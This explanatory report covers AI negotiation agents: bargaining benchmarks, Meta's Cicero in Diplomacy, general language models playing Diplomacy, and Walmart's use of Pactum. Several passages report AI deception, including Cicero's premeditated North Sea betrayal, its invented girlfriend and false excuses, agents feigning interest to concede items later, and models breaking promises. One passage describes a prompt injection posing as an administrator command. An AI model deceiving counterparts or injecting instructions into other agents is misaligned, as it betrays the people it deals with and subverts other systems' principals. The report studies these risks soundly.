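# Negotiation agents and persuasive AI in markets and diplomacy: uses and risks

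## What a negotiation agent does and what it could be used for

A negotiation agent is an AI system that exchanges offers and arguments in ordinary language to reach an agreement on behalf of a person, company or state, called the principal. The counterpart is the other side, either a human or another agent. The mandate is the set of goals, limits and permissions that the principal gives the agent beforehand. Today's negotiation agents run on language models, AI systems that learn to produce text, so they can bargain by email or chat with people who have never dealt with such a system.

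Older bargaining programs exchanged structured bids without conversation. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) was early work on neural networks that bargain in free text. The networks were trained on 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided some books, hats and balls, each knowing only their own values for the items. The strongest version practised against a model that imitated people, and before each message it simulated how the rest of the conversation might go. It outscored its human partners by 4.6 points to 4.2, but only 57% of those dialogues ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the model that only imitated people.

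### One cycle of an agent's work

Suppose a buyer wants a second-hand office chair and will pay up to $70, because a nearby shop sells the same model at that price. The seller will take $40 or more, because a dealer has offered $40. Each figure is a reservation value, the worst terms a party would accept. It comes from the party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), which is the shop for the buyer and the dealer for the seller. The $30 between the two limits is the surplus, the total gain from a deal compared with no deal. Neither side knows the other's limit, and the buyer has an agent do the bargaining.

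A negotiation agent starts with a mandate, the instructions it bargains under. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a mandate with four parts: background (the product, its retail price and the budget), a goal (the lowest possible price), a constraint (refuse anything above the budget) and guidelines, such as keeping the budget secret unless there is a need to reveal it. Nine models then bargained with one another over real cars, electronics and houses. Buyer agents running on DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, exceeded the budget in 1.7% of cases, compared with 11.8% for those on the small Qwen2.5-7B. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes one such purchase, in which an agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone agreed to pay $900. Agents with generous budgets also tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it dropped below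 their budget, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than that of agents with tight budgets. Part of that gap exists because an agent with a tight budget can only agree to a low price.

Price is the easiest part of a mandate to specify. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, contrasts a home seller, who cares mainly about price and speed, with a home buyer, who may weigh the commute, the schools, the layout and many other things. Nobody can write down all of these preferences in advance, so the mandate also has to specify when the agent may commit and when it must ask first.

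Next the agent estimates the counterpart's limits. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this step by having 13 models bargain against a simulated counterpart with a hidden reservation value (its limit), urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). With each new offer, the counterpart moves some fraction of the way from its last price to its limit, plus or minus some noise. The fraction depends on its urgency and stance and on how the agent has behaved. With no noise and a constant fraction, the limit would be easy to work out. If a seller's price falls from $80 to $70 to $62.50, the second drop is three quarters of the first, so the seller must be giving up a quarter of the remaining distance each time. The first drop of $10 was therefore a quarter of the distance from $80 to the limit, so the limit is $40 below $80, or $40.

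The models' estimates hardly improved with experience, and the frontier models' errors stayed flat or grew over ten rounds. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, this closed only 1% of the gap between its results and the best strategy they could compute. Revealing the actual traits closed the whole gap, so the model's difficulty was in acting well while still unsure of them. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, played badly even when told the actual traits.

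The agent then makes an offer. A buyer's agent that opens at $35 has room to go up, while one that opens at $60 has already given away two thirds of the surplus. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models. The best performer opened far from its limit and conceded in measured steps, which brought it the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. The most accommodating model came last on both when buying. However, five models is a small sample, and their instructions all recommended a bold opening, so the pattern may not hold for agents with other instructions.

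The agent also writes messages, and it helps to keep these separate from its offers, because a free-text line such as "I've seen these for $50" could be a bid, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore gave their agents separate commands for making a binding offer, sending a message, accepting or rejecting, and quitting. A counterpart's messages can still lead an agent to a worse deal. In the TERMS-Bench simulator, the message never changed the price the counterpart had already chosen, yet all 13 models captured less surplus from counterparts whose tone revealed their stance than from those with a muted tone, by about one to six percentage points. Warm messages led agents to concede too much, and pressure made their play brittle.

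Last, the agent decides whether to accept, continue or walk away by comparing the current offer with the principal's reservation value and with what another round might bring. Some of Zhu's buyer agents kept haggling after the seller named a final price, until the 30-round limit ended the talks. Training can shift this decision in either direction. When Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models on examples of good bargaining, the models' share of the surplus roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the number of deals but reduced the models' share, because the reward did not distinguish a sensible walk-away from a bad acceptance. Recent models have less trouble with hard limits. Seven of the 13 models in TERMS-Bench committed no serious breach in 1,800 negotiations each, and the worst committed one in about 2% of its negotiations.

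### How a price divides the surplus

At a price of *p* dollars the buyer gains 70 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 40, so the two gains always add up to 30. A price of $55 gives each side $15. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of honesty in bargaining models, uses this midpoint to judge which side came out ahead. If the talks fail, the buyer pays the shop $70, the seller takes the dealer's $40, and together they lose the $30. A buyer who walks out over a final offer of $62 gives up a gain of $8 to deny the seller a gain of $22. People do behave like this. Many of those who faced the tougher agents in the 2017 experiment preferred zero points to giving in.

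Deals also fail because the limits are private. A seller who would take $40 has a reason to act as though the limit were $60, a buyer has a similar reason to understate the most they would pay, and sometimes both hold out too long. Some of this loss is unavoidable. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the parties cannot be sure that a gain exists, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Larsen (2019), in *The losses from failed negotiations*, measured the loss in the American wholesale used-car trade, where buyer and seller bargain by phone if the auction price falls short of the seller's secret minimum. He inferred the range of their limits from the auction prices and the sellers' first responses. Between 17% and 24% of negotiations failed although a gain existed, which wasted 12–23% of the available surplus, or several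 hundred dollars to more than $1,000 a car. That is more than the unavoidable loss, so better bargaining could in principle recover some of it.

Agents already reach agreement in most negotiations where a deal is possible. In TERMS-Bench, every model except GPT-4o-mini did so more than nine times out of ten. The share of the surplus they won for the principal varied much more. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% on average and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro 52%, or about $21 and $16 of the $30 in the chair example, even though Doubao closed slightly more deals. That difference matters to the principal, but it is a transfer between the two parties and doesn't increase their combined gain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, also considers the joint result. It proposes that a firm check four things before it delegates purchasing: whether deals close, how many rounds they take,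 what share of the possible surplus they realise, and how much of that remains after the cost of delay.

### Trading across issues

Negotiating a second issue, such as the delivery date, can increase the surplus, but only if one side values a change more than it costs the other. Suppose the chair normally arrives in two weeks, the buyer would pay $15 more to have it by Friday, and the earlier trip would cost the seller $5. With Friday delivery, the buyer's limit rises to $85, the seller's to $45 and the surplus to $40. A price of $65 then gives each side $20, compared with $15 each from the original deal at $55. If the earlier trip cost the seller $20 instead, Friday delivery would reduce the surplus by $5, so they should keep the two-week date.

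The parties have to learn each other's priorities to find such trades, but revealing them can weaken a party's position. A seller who discovers how much the buyer wants the chair by Friday can hold out for $80, which leaves the buyer with $5, less than under the plain deal. Bergemann and colleagues cite older research on human bargaining which found that negotiators often miss these trades even when they mean to cooperate, and this risk may be one reason. Software can try to infer the other side's priorities without asking. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an automated negotiator that updates an estimate of its opponent's priorities with every bid, based on how often the same terms recur, and uses the estimate to decide when to concede.

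### Three players and the price of trust

A coalition is a group of parties who coordinate to get an outcome that none could get alone. In two-party bargaining, the main uncertainty is whether and how the parties will agree, but with three or more parties, as *The Online Coalition Game* points out, it is often who will be included in the agreement.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo must divide 100 points by majority vote. If they start with equal thirds, Ann and Ben can vote themselves 50 each and leave Cleo nothing. Cleo can then offer Ben 60 and keep 40, which is better for both of them, and Ann can reply by offering Cleo 50. The bidding can go on forever, because in any division at least one player holds something, and the other two can outvote that player and share it. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for its own members the core, and in this game the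 core is empty. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Core*, give the general rule that the core of a winner-take-all game like this one is empty unless some player has a veto. *Exclusionary bargaining behavior in 14 countries*, which reports experiments with groups of three, lists cabinet posts, public budgets and partnership profits among the things that people divide under similar conditions.

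Promises decide such games, and the value of a promise depends on how likely its maker is to keep it. Suppose Ann offers Ben 50 points for his vote and Cleo offers 60. If Ben is certain Ann will keep her word but thinks Cleo will keep hers only four times in five, and he gets nothing when she breaks it, Cleo's offer is worth 48 to him and he stays with Ann. Cleo would have to offer more than 62.5 to win him over. Ann's reputation therefore saves her 12.5 points on the vote, and a player who could fake that reputation would save as much. Cicero, an agent that made alliances with human players of the board game Diplomacy, had to win trust under the same conditions. Agents may start at a disadvantage in earning trust. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats their promises as cheap talk, because anyone can start or delete an agent at will and it may have no lasting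 reputation to lose, and tests contracts as a remedy.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means using communication to change what someone believes or does, and nearly every bargaining message is an attempt at it. A seller's agent might write, "This model costs $140 new, and here is last year's receipt." This gives the buyer a reason they can check.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's judgement. A selling agent might tell a buyer, "The owner has kept this chair back for you all week and will be so hurt if you drop out now. Sixty seconds, yes or no?" This may all be true, but it pressures the buyer with guilt and a deadline, neither of which affects what the chair is worth to them.

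Deception means causing a false belief in someone to gain an outcome. "Another buyer has just offered me $65" is deceptive if no such buyer exists. A true sentence can also deceive, as "Lots of people have asked about it" does if they all lost interest on hearing about the cracked base. Silence about one's own limit is not deception, because both sides expect it and neither forms a false belief. But a seller with a limit of $40 who writes "I can't go below $60" is lying, even if the line is common among human hagglers.

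An agent can learn to deceive without being told to. Lewis and colleagues trained agents on dialogues in which people were generally honest, then rewarded the agents only for points. The agents learned to feign interest in items that were worth nothing to them so that they could "concede" them later. In one dialogue, only the hats had any value to the agent. It first demanded the books as well, then gave them up as a compromise and finished with the maximum score.

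### Proposed uses

Most proposed uses rest on the economic argument that bargaining takes time and skill, and an agent greatly reduces how much of both people need. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first where people already pay intermediaries, or where one side bargains far more often than the other. In procurement, a company holds many contracts too small to justify a negotiator's time, and Walmart already uses software from Pactum to negotiate supplier contracts. Someone who buys a car every few years faces a dealer who sells cars daily, and an agent could bargain with twenty dealers at once and keep going for weeks. Likewise, a worker negotiates pay a few times in a career with an employer who does it constantly. Savings on household bills are often too small to justify an hour on the phone; MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* mentions internet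 discounts, mobile contracts and insurance. In a dispute, a lawyer can cost more than the sum at stake, so an inexpensive agent might help people settle claims they would otherwise drop. A small state with few diplomats might use agents to prepare for more talks than its staff could cover.

If agents are so cheap that everyone can send one to every counterpart, the counterparts will get more approaches than they can handle, just as Shahidi and colleagues expect employers to get too many AI-written job applications. An agent that comes free with a shopping platform may also steer its user towards the platform's own interests, and MIT IDE warns that the user can't tell whether the agent found the best offer or a sponsored one. A weak agent can also lose its user money. In Zhu's experiments, buyers with weak agents paid up to 2% more when facing a seller's strong agent than buyers with equally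 strong agents did, and sellers with weak agents received up to 14% less.

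## Cicero: an agent that made alliances with human players of Diplomacy

In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, the first AI system to play the board game Diplomacy at a strong human level. AI had already beaten the best players of chess, Go and poker, but in those games talking to an opponent doesn't help. In Diplomacy a player who can't persuade anyone to cooperate rarely does well. Cicero had to negotiate in ordinary language with six people, any of whom might lie to it or ally with someone else.

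### The game

Each of the seven players controls a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit orders for their armies and fleets simultaneously. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. If a French army attacks a German army in Munich without support, the attack fails. With Italian support, France has the strength of two units against one and takes the region. Players therefore need one another to advance, but nothing enforces their agreements, and an ally who promised support can attack instead.

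Most games end without an outright winner. In Meta's test, games stopped after the game year 1908, and each player's score was the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. A player with 12 centres whose surviving rivals hold 8, 6, 4 and 4 scores 144 out of 276, or 52%, with only 35% of the centres. The average score is always one seventh, or about 14%.

### How Cicero planned and talked

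*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combined a planning program with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained Cicero on games people had played on webDiplomacy.net. About 40,000 of these games included the players' conversations, which totaled nearly 13 million messages.

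Cicero begins by predicting what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far. A model that imitates human players makes the first guess, but imitation alone is easy to exploit. Meta (2022) gives the example of an opponent who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the training games, people wrote such things only after an agreement, so an imitator might leave Paris even if there was no agreement and the move was a blunder.

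A planning algorithm called piKL corrects the guess. It assumes that each player wants a high expected score *u* but also tends to act as people usually do in the same position, so the player maximises *u* − *λD*. Here *D* measures how far the player's choices stray from the imitation model's prediction, and *λ* sets the penalty for straying. The solution multiplies the imitation model's probability for each move by exp(*u*/*λ*) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

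Suppose that after a friendly exchange with France, people playing England would retreat 90% of the time and attack 10%, and that attacking would raise England's expected share of the score by 0.1. With *λ* at 0.5, the predicted chance of an attack is 12%, close to the human rate of 10%. It rises to 45% with *λ* at 0.05 and 94% with *λ* at 0.02. The algorithm repeats this calculation for the players in turn, each time responding to the average of its earlier predictions, and Cicero then picks the move that does best against the resulting predictions.

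One of the paper's examples shows how conversation changes Cicero's plan. Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero estimates the chance of an English retreat at 85% and pulls its own forces back. If England replies with hostility, Cicero estimates the chance of an attack at about 90% and keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees but also asks France to leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because moving them would leave France exposed.

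Cicero then uses the plan to guide its messages. Before writing to a player, it gives the language model an intent, which is a set of moves for Cicero and the recipient. Cicero's part is the move it currently plans to make, and the recipient's part is the plausible move that would help Cicero most. An intent in which Cicero enters Bulgaria with the recipient's help might produce the message "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Cicero recomputes the intent every time it sends or receives a message.

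To train the model to follow intents, the researchers had to label millions of old messages with the moves they referred to. The moves players actually made were unreliable labels, because some players had lied and others had changed their plans later in the conversation. A separate model, trained only on exchanges that looked truthful, inferred the labels. Experts rated messages from 126 game situations and found that 93% of Cicero's messages fitted its plan, compared with 83% for a version that saw the board but had no intent.

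Finally, Cicero writes several candidate messages and filters out the bad ones. A group of 16 classifiers screens for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter screens for messages that contradict the intent and caught 65% of them. A further filter estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour and blocks any that would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as one telling a neighbour about a coming attack.

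### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods, sending 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

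The players did not know that one of their opponents was an AI. The website mentions that it takes part in AI research, but the researchers told players about Cicero only afterwards, when they also asked permission to publish the conversations. In the supplement to their paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that they withheld this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and because they expected players who knew about it to favour it or gang up on it. In their earlier experiments without conversation, several players had tried to identify the AI in order to attack it. No message during the 40 games showed that a player believed they were talking to a machine, though one player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game.

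Meta suggested that the same methods could produce an assistant that teaches someone a skill over many conversations, or video-game characters that understand what a player is trying to do. Brown and colleagues also warned that an agent that steers conversation towards a goal could learn to manipulate people, and could defraud someone of money as easily as teach them. They called for more research on safeguards before anyone deployed the technology, and pointed to work on detecting machine-written text and to rules that make bots identify themselves. Meta nevertheless released Cicero's code with the paper.

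### The dispute over its honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues reported that Cicero had reached this level while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", in a game where lying is common. Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the game transcripts in *AI Deception* (2023) and disagreed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea if anyone invaded. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they could go ahead with the move. In the same game, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

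In another example, a technical failure interrupted Cicero for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Mike Lewis of Meta's Cicero team had already defended the agent in 2022, writing on social media that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally but sometimes changed its mind. On this view, each message matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it, and Cicero broke promises only because its plans later changed. Park and colleagues reply that this can't explain the North Sea case, which they call premeditated deception, because Cicero made its promise to England after it had planned the attack with Germany.

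An essay on the forum LessWrong, *we need to talk about cicero*, examines the same exchange and finds the defence technically possible. Cicero recomputed its plan after every message, so it could have planned to attack England, then to defend it, then to attack it again. The essay disputes that this would make Cicero honest. Someone who signs a lease and then backs out because of an unexpected job offer has changed their mind, but a plan that can change with every message is too unstable for anyone to rely on. It adds that whether the messages and moves together mislead the other player matters more to that player than what happens inside the system.

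The transcripts alone don't show whether Cicero planned to defend England when it promised to; that would require a record of the intent behind each message. But the design shows how false statements could get through. The filter meant to block messages that contradicted the plan missed about a third of them, so Cicero may have made some promises that never matched any plan. Cicero chose its own intended move only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people filled in the moves for later turns. The intent also didn't cover Cicero's past or private life, so a made-up girlfriend didn't conflict with it.

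Cicero's messages also did little to constrain its own moves. When choosing a move, it gave only a small weight (*λ* = 0.003) to what a person would do after the same conversation. On the scale of the earlier example, if the conversation made one move 90 times likelier than another, Cicero would still choose the unlikely move if that move raised Cicero's expected score by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

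Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, described how it behaved in an account that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) published in *AI Finds A Way*. He confirms that Cicero generally did not lie about its moves. When it planned to attack a player, it usually stopped writing to them, because every honest message would have revealed the attack and the filter blocked such messages. On the next turn, it often apologised to a player it still wanted to work with and claimed not to have seen their message in time. Players often forgave this as an honest mistake, at least the first time. Zijlstra thinks Cicero picked up the excuse from human players, who often say the same thing after a silence.

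This behaviour fits this report's definition of deception, since the excuse gave players a false belief that kept them cooperating. The honesty controls may have encouraged it by ruling out most lies about the current turn and leaving silence and excuses as the remaining ways to hide an attack. A company that tells its negotiation agent never to misstate an offer could run into the same problem.

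### Talk or tactics

Cicero's score does not show how much its conversation contributed, because it was also an excellent tactician. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the effects of conversation and tactics. They ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four played in silence. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, messages about moves only, or random messages from old games.

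The kind of message hardly affected the results. Players using the best kind gained 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages, a difference within the margin of error. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. But copies of the same program already predict one another's moves in the same way, so they may benefit less from exchanging messages than a program playing with people would.

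The researchers then ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero and knew that at least one opponent was an AI. Cicero won 20 of them. None of these games included a silent version of Cicero, so they don't measure how much talking helped Cicero against people, but they can be used to compare how the two sides talked.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation, and used Cicero's intents as its planned moves. An attempt succeeded if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts. Cicero was also harder to persuade than people were, changing its plans in only 8.6% of people's attempts.

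Cicero also appears to have broken fewer promises than people did. The researchers' software flagged a broken commitment in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of the messages people sent one another. Only about half of the flags were correct, so the difference is uncertain. The software could not detect false excuses or silence before an attack, the habits Zijlstra describes.

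Players nevertheless suspected Cicero more than they suspected each other, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor judges in general, and correctly identified only five lies in the messages between people. They also lied more to Cicero. By their own account, they sent it 273 deliberate lies (roughly 5% of their messages to it) and sent one another 45 (roughly 2%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold grudges. By the end of a game, most players could tell which opponents were machines, and those who had played with Cicero before were better at it.

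### General language models at the board

Cicero could only play Diplomacy, and it needed a large collection of human games to learn from. By 2025, general language models could play the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) converted the board into text, listed the legal moves and let the models negotiate and give orders. They had each model play France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

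Instructions made a large difference. Devstral-Small tended to leave its units where they were. When the researchers forcefully told it to attack, its wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine in ten. No people took part, so these results do not show how the models would compare with Cicero's opponents.

The models often broke their promises. Duffy and colleagues took eight games for each of four models and used another language model to find the promises and check them against the next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's, which count broken commitments per message, and they don't measure deception alone. All four models broke promises to support another player's unit at least about two thirds of the time, but general models also struggled to write valid support orders. Some of the apparent betrayals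 may therefore have been mistakes, though the ally lost the support either way.

Another experiment put a model in charge of Turkey when every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave the model one round of talks to improve relations. Mistral-Small, another small model, played all the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The most effective method was a prompt injection, which is text planted in a message so that another AI system treats it as an instruction. An injected command that claimed to come from an administrator succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lying, and it changed the other powers' attitudes more than twice as much as the best ordinary persuasion. An agent that negotiates with other agents is therefore exposed to a kind of attack that would not work on a person.

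In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people negotiate. They used a language model to label eight tactics in thousands of human games, including reasoning, compliments, apologies and building rapport. Players who used any of these more tended to gain more supply centres that game year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation with gains, at 0.24, followed by rapport at 0.20. These correlations are modest and may not be causal. Players who wrote more used more of every tactic, and a player who is doing well may have more to talk about.

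The researchers then gave three small models 1,000 situations from human games and asked each to write the next reply. All three shared personal thoughts and reassured the other player less than people did. One model, trained to imitate a reasoning model with a focus on mathematics and code, differed most from the human pattern. Further training on messages from people who were gaining ground made all three write more like people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. Li and colleagues did not test whether this helped the models win.

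*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study with stronger models, does connect talk to winning. The researchers built a four-player conquest game with simpler tactics than Diplomacy, in which each player has a secret goal and can make private, non-binding agreements. Forty people played a total of 82 games, with one person against three AI agents in each game, and won 41.5% of them. From the same starting positions, a mix of six models won 22%, and the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6%, about the same as the people.

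When the researchers stopped an agent from negotiating in this game, its win rate fell from 22% to 12%. Talking had made little difference when Cicero played against copies of itself, but this game was designed to reward cooperation and to require less tactical skill.

People bargained harder than the agents. They made more counter-offers, left more talks without a deal and promised to send troops to a partner in about one in 16 deals, compared with more than one in three for the mix of models. People kept 65% of their agreements, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 78%. Yet Gemini's private reasoning showed that it had sent a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations. When O'Neill and colleagues told the mix of models to deceive where necessary, the models' win rate rose from 22% to 33%. Telling them to ask for better terms raised it to 31%, so most of the gain did not require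 instructions to deceive.

### Bargaining under an AI label

Cicero's 40 games don't show how people would have treated it if they had known it was an AI. Wongkamjan's players knew that an AI was present and lied to it more, but Cicero also wrote and played differently from a person, so they may have been reacting to its behaviour. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) isolated the effect of the label by using only human players. They put 2,234 people into groups of three and labelled each player "Human" or "AI". Players saw the other two labels but not their own.

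Each group divided 12 points in each of ten rounds, with the same members and labels throughout. Any two players could settle a round by agreeing on a division and holding it for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. The points lost value steadily over two minutes, so delay cost everyone money. Players could communicate only by selecting divisions on a grid.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.73 a round and those labelled human earned £0.88, a difference of about 18%. The gap began with the opening offers. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, they offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players labelled AI, who did not know they had that label, also offered more to opponents labelled human, 3.2 points compared with 2.6.

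Exclusion explains only part of the loss. Players labelled AI were in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. When they were included, they received £0.87 on average instead of £1.00, and Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to these worse terms. The difference remained when all three players joined the agreement. A company that checked only how often its agent got into deals would miss most of the loss.

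The label cost £0.22 a round when the group had two supposed humans and one supposed AI, but £0.12 when it had one human and two AIs. An agent that discloses that it is an AI may therefore do worst when it is the only machine among people, as Cicero was in the league.

Some participants read that an AI player was an independent agent, and others read that it might be acting for a person. The gap was £0.16 for the first group and £0.15 for the second, so there was little sign that people treated the AI better when a human stood to lose. Disclosing that an agent is an AI could therefore reduce the value of a deal for its principal, even if the agent bargains as well as a person would. This also gives principals a financial reason to hide their use of AI, which disclosure laws have to overcome.

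Real agents might do better or worse than these figures suggest. They can explain an offer or build a relationship in conversation, which the experiment did not allow, and Godazgar and colleagues cite other studies in which the penalty was smaller when AI agents acted fairly. In this experiment, the gap showed no clear change over ten rounds with the same partners. But the players labelled AI did not know about the label, so they had no reason to try to regain the trust they had lost because of it.

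## Walmart and Pactum: software that negotiates supplier contracts

A large company negotiates hard with a few suppliers and barely at all with the rest. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, the major suppliers typically make up about 20% of all suppliers and receive 80% of the budget. The others, known as tail-end suppliers, generally get standard take-it-or-leave-it terms because their contracts are so small.

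Pactum, which Martin Rand and two fellow Estonians founded in about 2019, sells software that negotiates these contracts by chat. Pactum reports that one global manufacturer completed more than 11,000 automated negotiations over $131 million of spending and saved $1.2 million. That is 0.9% of the spending, or about $110 per negotiation, which helps explain why people rarely negotiate these contracts themselves.

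### Inside one negotiation

According to *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021), the company and Pactum's staff first write the chatbot's mandate. They set targets for price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, decide which trade-offs among these the company would accept, and fix the limits it will not cross. The chatbot then asks the supplier questions to learn its preferences, and looks for the combination of terms worth most to the company that the supplier will still find satisfactory. It also uses techniques from human negotiators, such as repeating back what the supplier has just written.

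A company and its supplier can trade several terms besides price. The company might pay sooner in return for a discount, offer to order more, or replace a clause that lets it end the contract at any time with a promise of 60 days' written notice. In an example from Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach*, a supplier currently paid 30 days after invoicing chooses one of three offers, agreeing to wait 75 days in exchange for an invitation to every future tender. In another, the agent asks for a 2% year-end discount, the supplier offers 1.5%, and the agent accepts because 1.5% is within its range.

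If a supplier wants something outside the limits, the software passes the case to the company's staff. Companies differ on whether a person must approve deals within those limits. According to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025), an expert at the shipping company Maersk approves each final agreement, while Walmart lets its software settle restocking terms for some frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval.

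### The Walmart pilot and what followed

Walmart tested Pactum's chatbot in Canada on suppliers of goods and services it uses but does not sell, such as carts and fleet services. *Harvard Business Review* published the results in 2022. According to Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023), which summarises them, Walmart invited 100 tail-end suppliers and reached agreement with 64%, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* gives the 64% as a share of the suppliers who took part, which would mean fewer than 64 deals if some invited suppliers did not take part.

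Later figures are higher. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*, Pactum said in January 2023 that Walmart's agreement rate was 68% and its average saving was 3%. Later that year, MIT Sloan Management Review reported average savings of 7–10%, after Walmart had extended the chatbot to mid-sized suppliers and more countries. Because the mix of contracts had changed, the rise doesn't show that the software had become better at negotiating.

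Maersk has used Pactum since 2021 to hire trucks at short notice. Maersk approves haulers for a region in advance, and the chatbot agrees terms with one of them when a truck is needed. Maersk is also an investor in Pactum, as Bloomberg's *Pactum Lands $20 Million in Maersk-Backed Funding* (2024) reported, so it has a financial interest in the company's success. Some accounts give larger figures for automated spending, such as $7 billion at Walmart International and $1 billion a year at Maersk, but these include electronic auctions, in which suppliers bid against one another, as well as negotiation by chatbot.

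MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (June 2026) listed Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that use AI agents for supplier deals at scale, but the detailed counts come only from Pactum. In late 2026, Pactum claimed to have run more than 50,000 negotiations for over 50 companies in campaigns that sent the same request to many suppliers at once. It said these won $21 million in discounts, or about $420 per negotiation, on top of any gain from paying suppliers later. It also claimed more than 2,500 negotiations at Honeywell, covering nearly $500 million. That averages almost $200,000 per negotiation, compared with about $12,000 at the manufacturer, so some customers now use the software well beyond their smallest contracts. Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* reports average savings of 11% where suppliers compete and 5.2% where there is only one, far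 above the manufacturer's 0.9%.

### When both sides use agents

In these deployments, a person usually negotiates for the supplier. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* examined language models bargaining for both sides. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment.

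In the main experiment, nine models each bargained against copies of themselves, 2,160 times in all. They agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. Deals for the wrong quantity accounted for most of the lost surplus, and failed talks for about a quarter.

The models took 2.98 rounds on average, though, while perfectly rational players would need 1.25. Such players settle in the first round if the buyer opens. If the seller opens, they average 1.5 rounds, because the seller's best offer is one that a high-demand buyer accepts at once and a low-demand buyer answers with a counter-offer that ends the talks in round two. When the models opened as sellers, they instead proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly midway between the two levels of demand, which suited neither kind of buyer.

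The researchers measured the loss from delay by multiplying each side's profit by a fixed factor for every round after the first. A $1,000 profit agreed in round three is worth $810 with a factor of 0.9 and $160 with a factor of 0.4. On this measure, delay reduced profits by between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, depending on the factors. The slowest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, captured 98.7% of the surplus before the adjustment and 50.8% after it.

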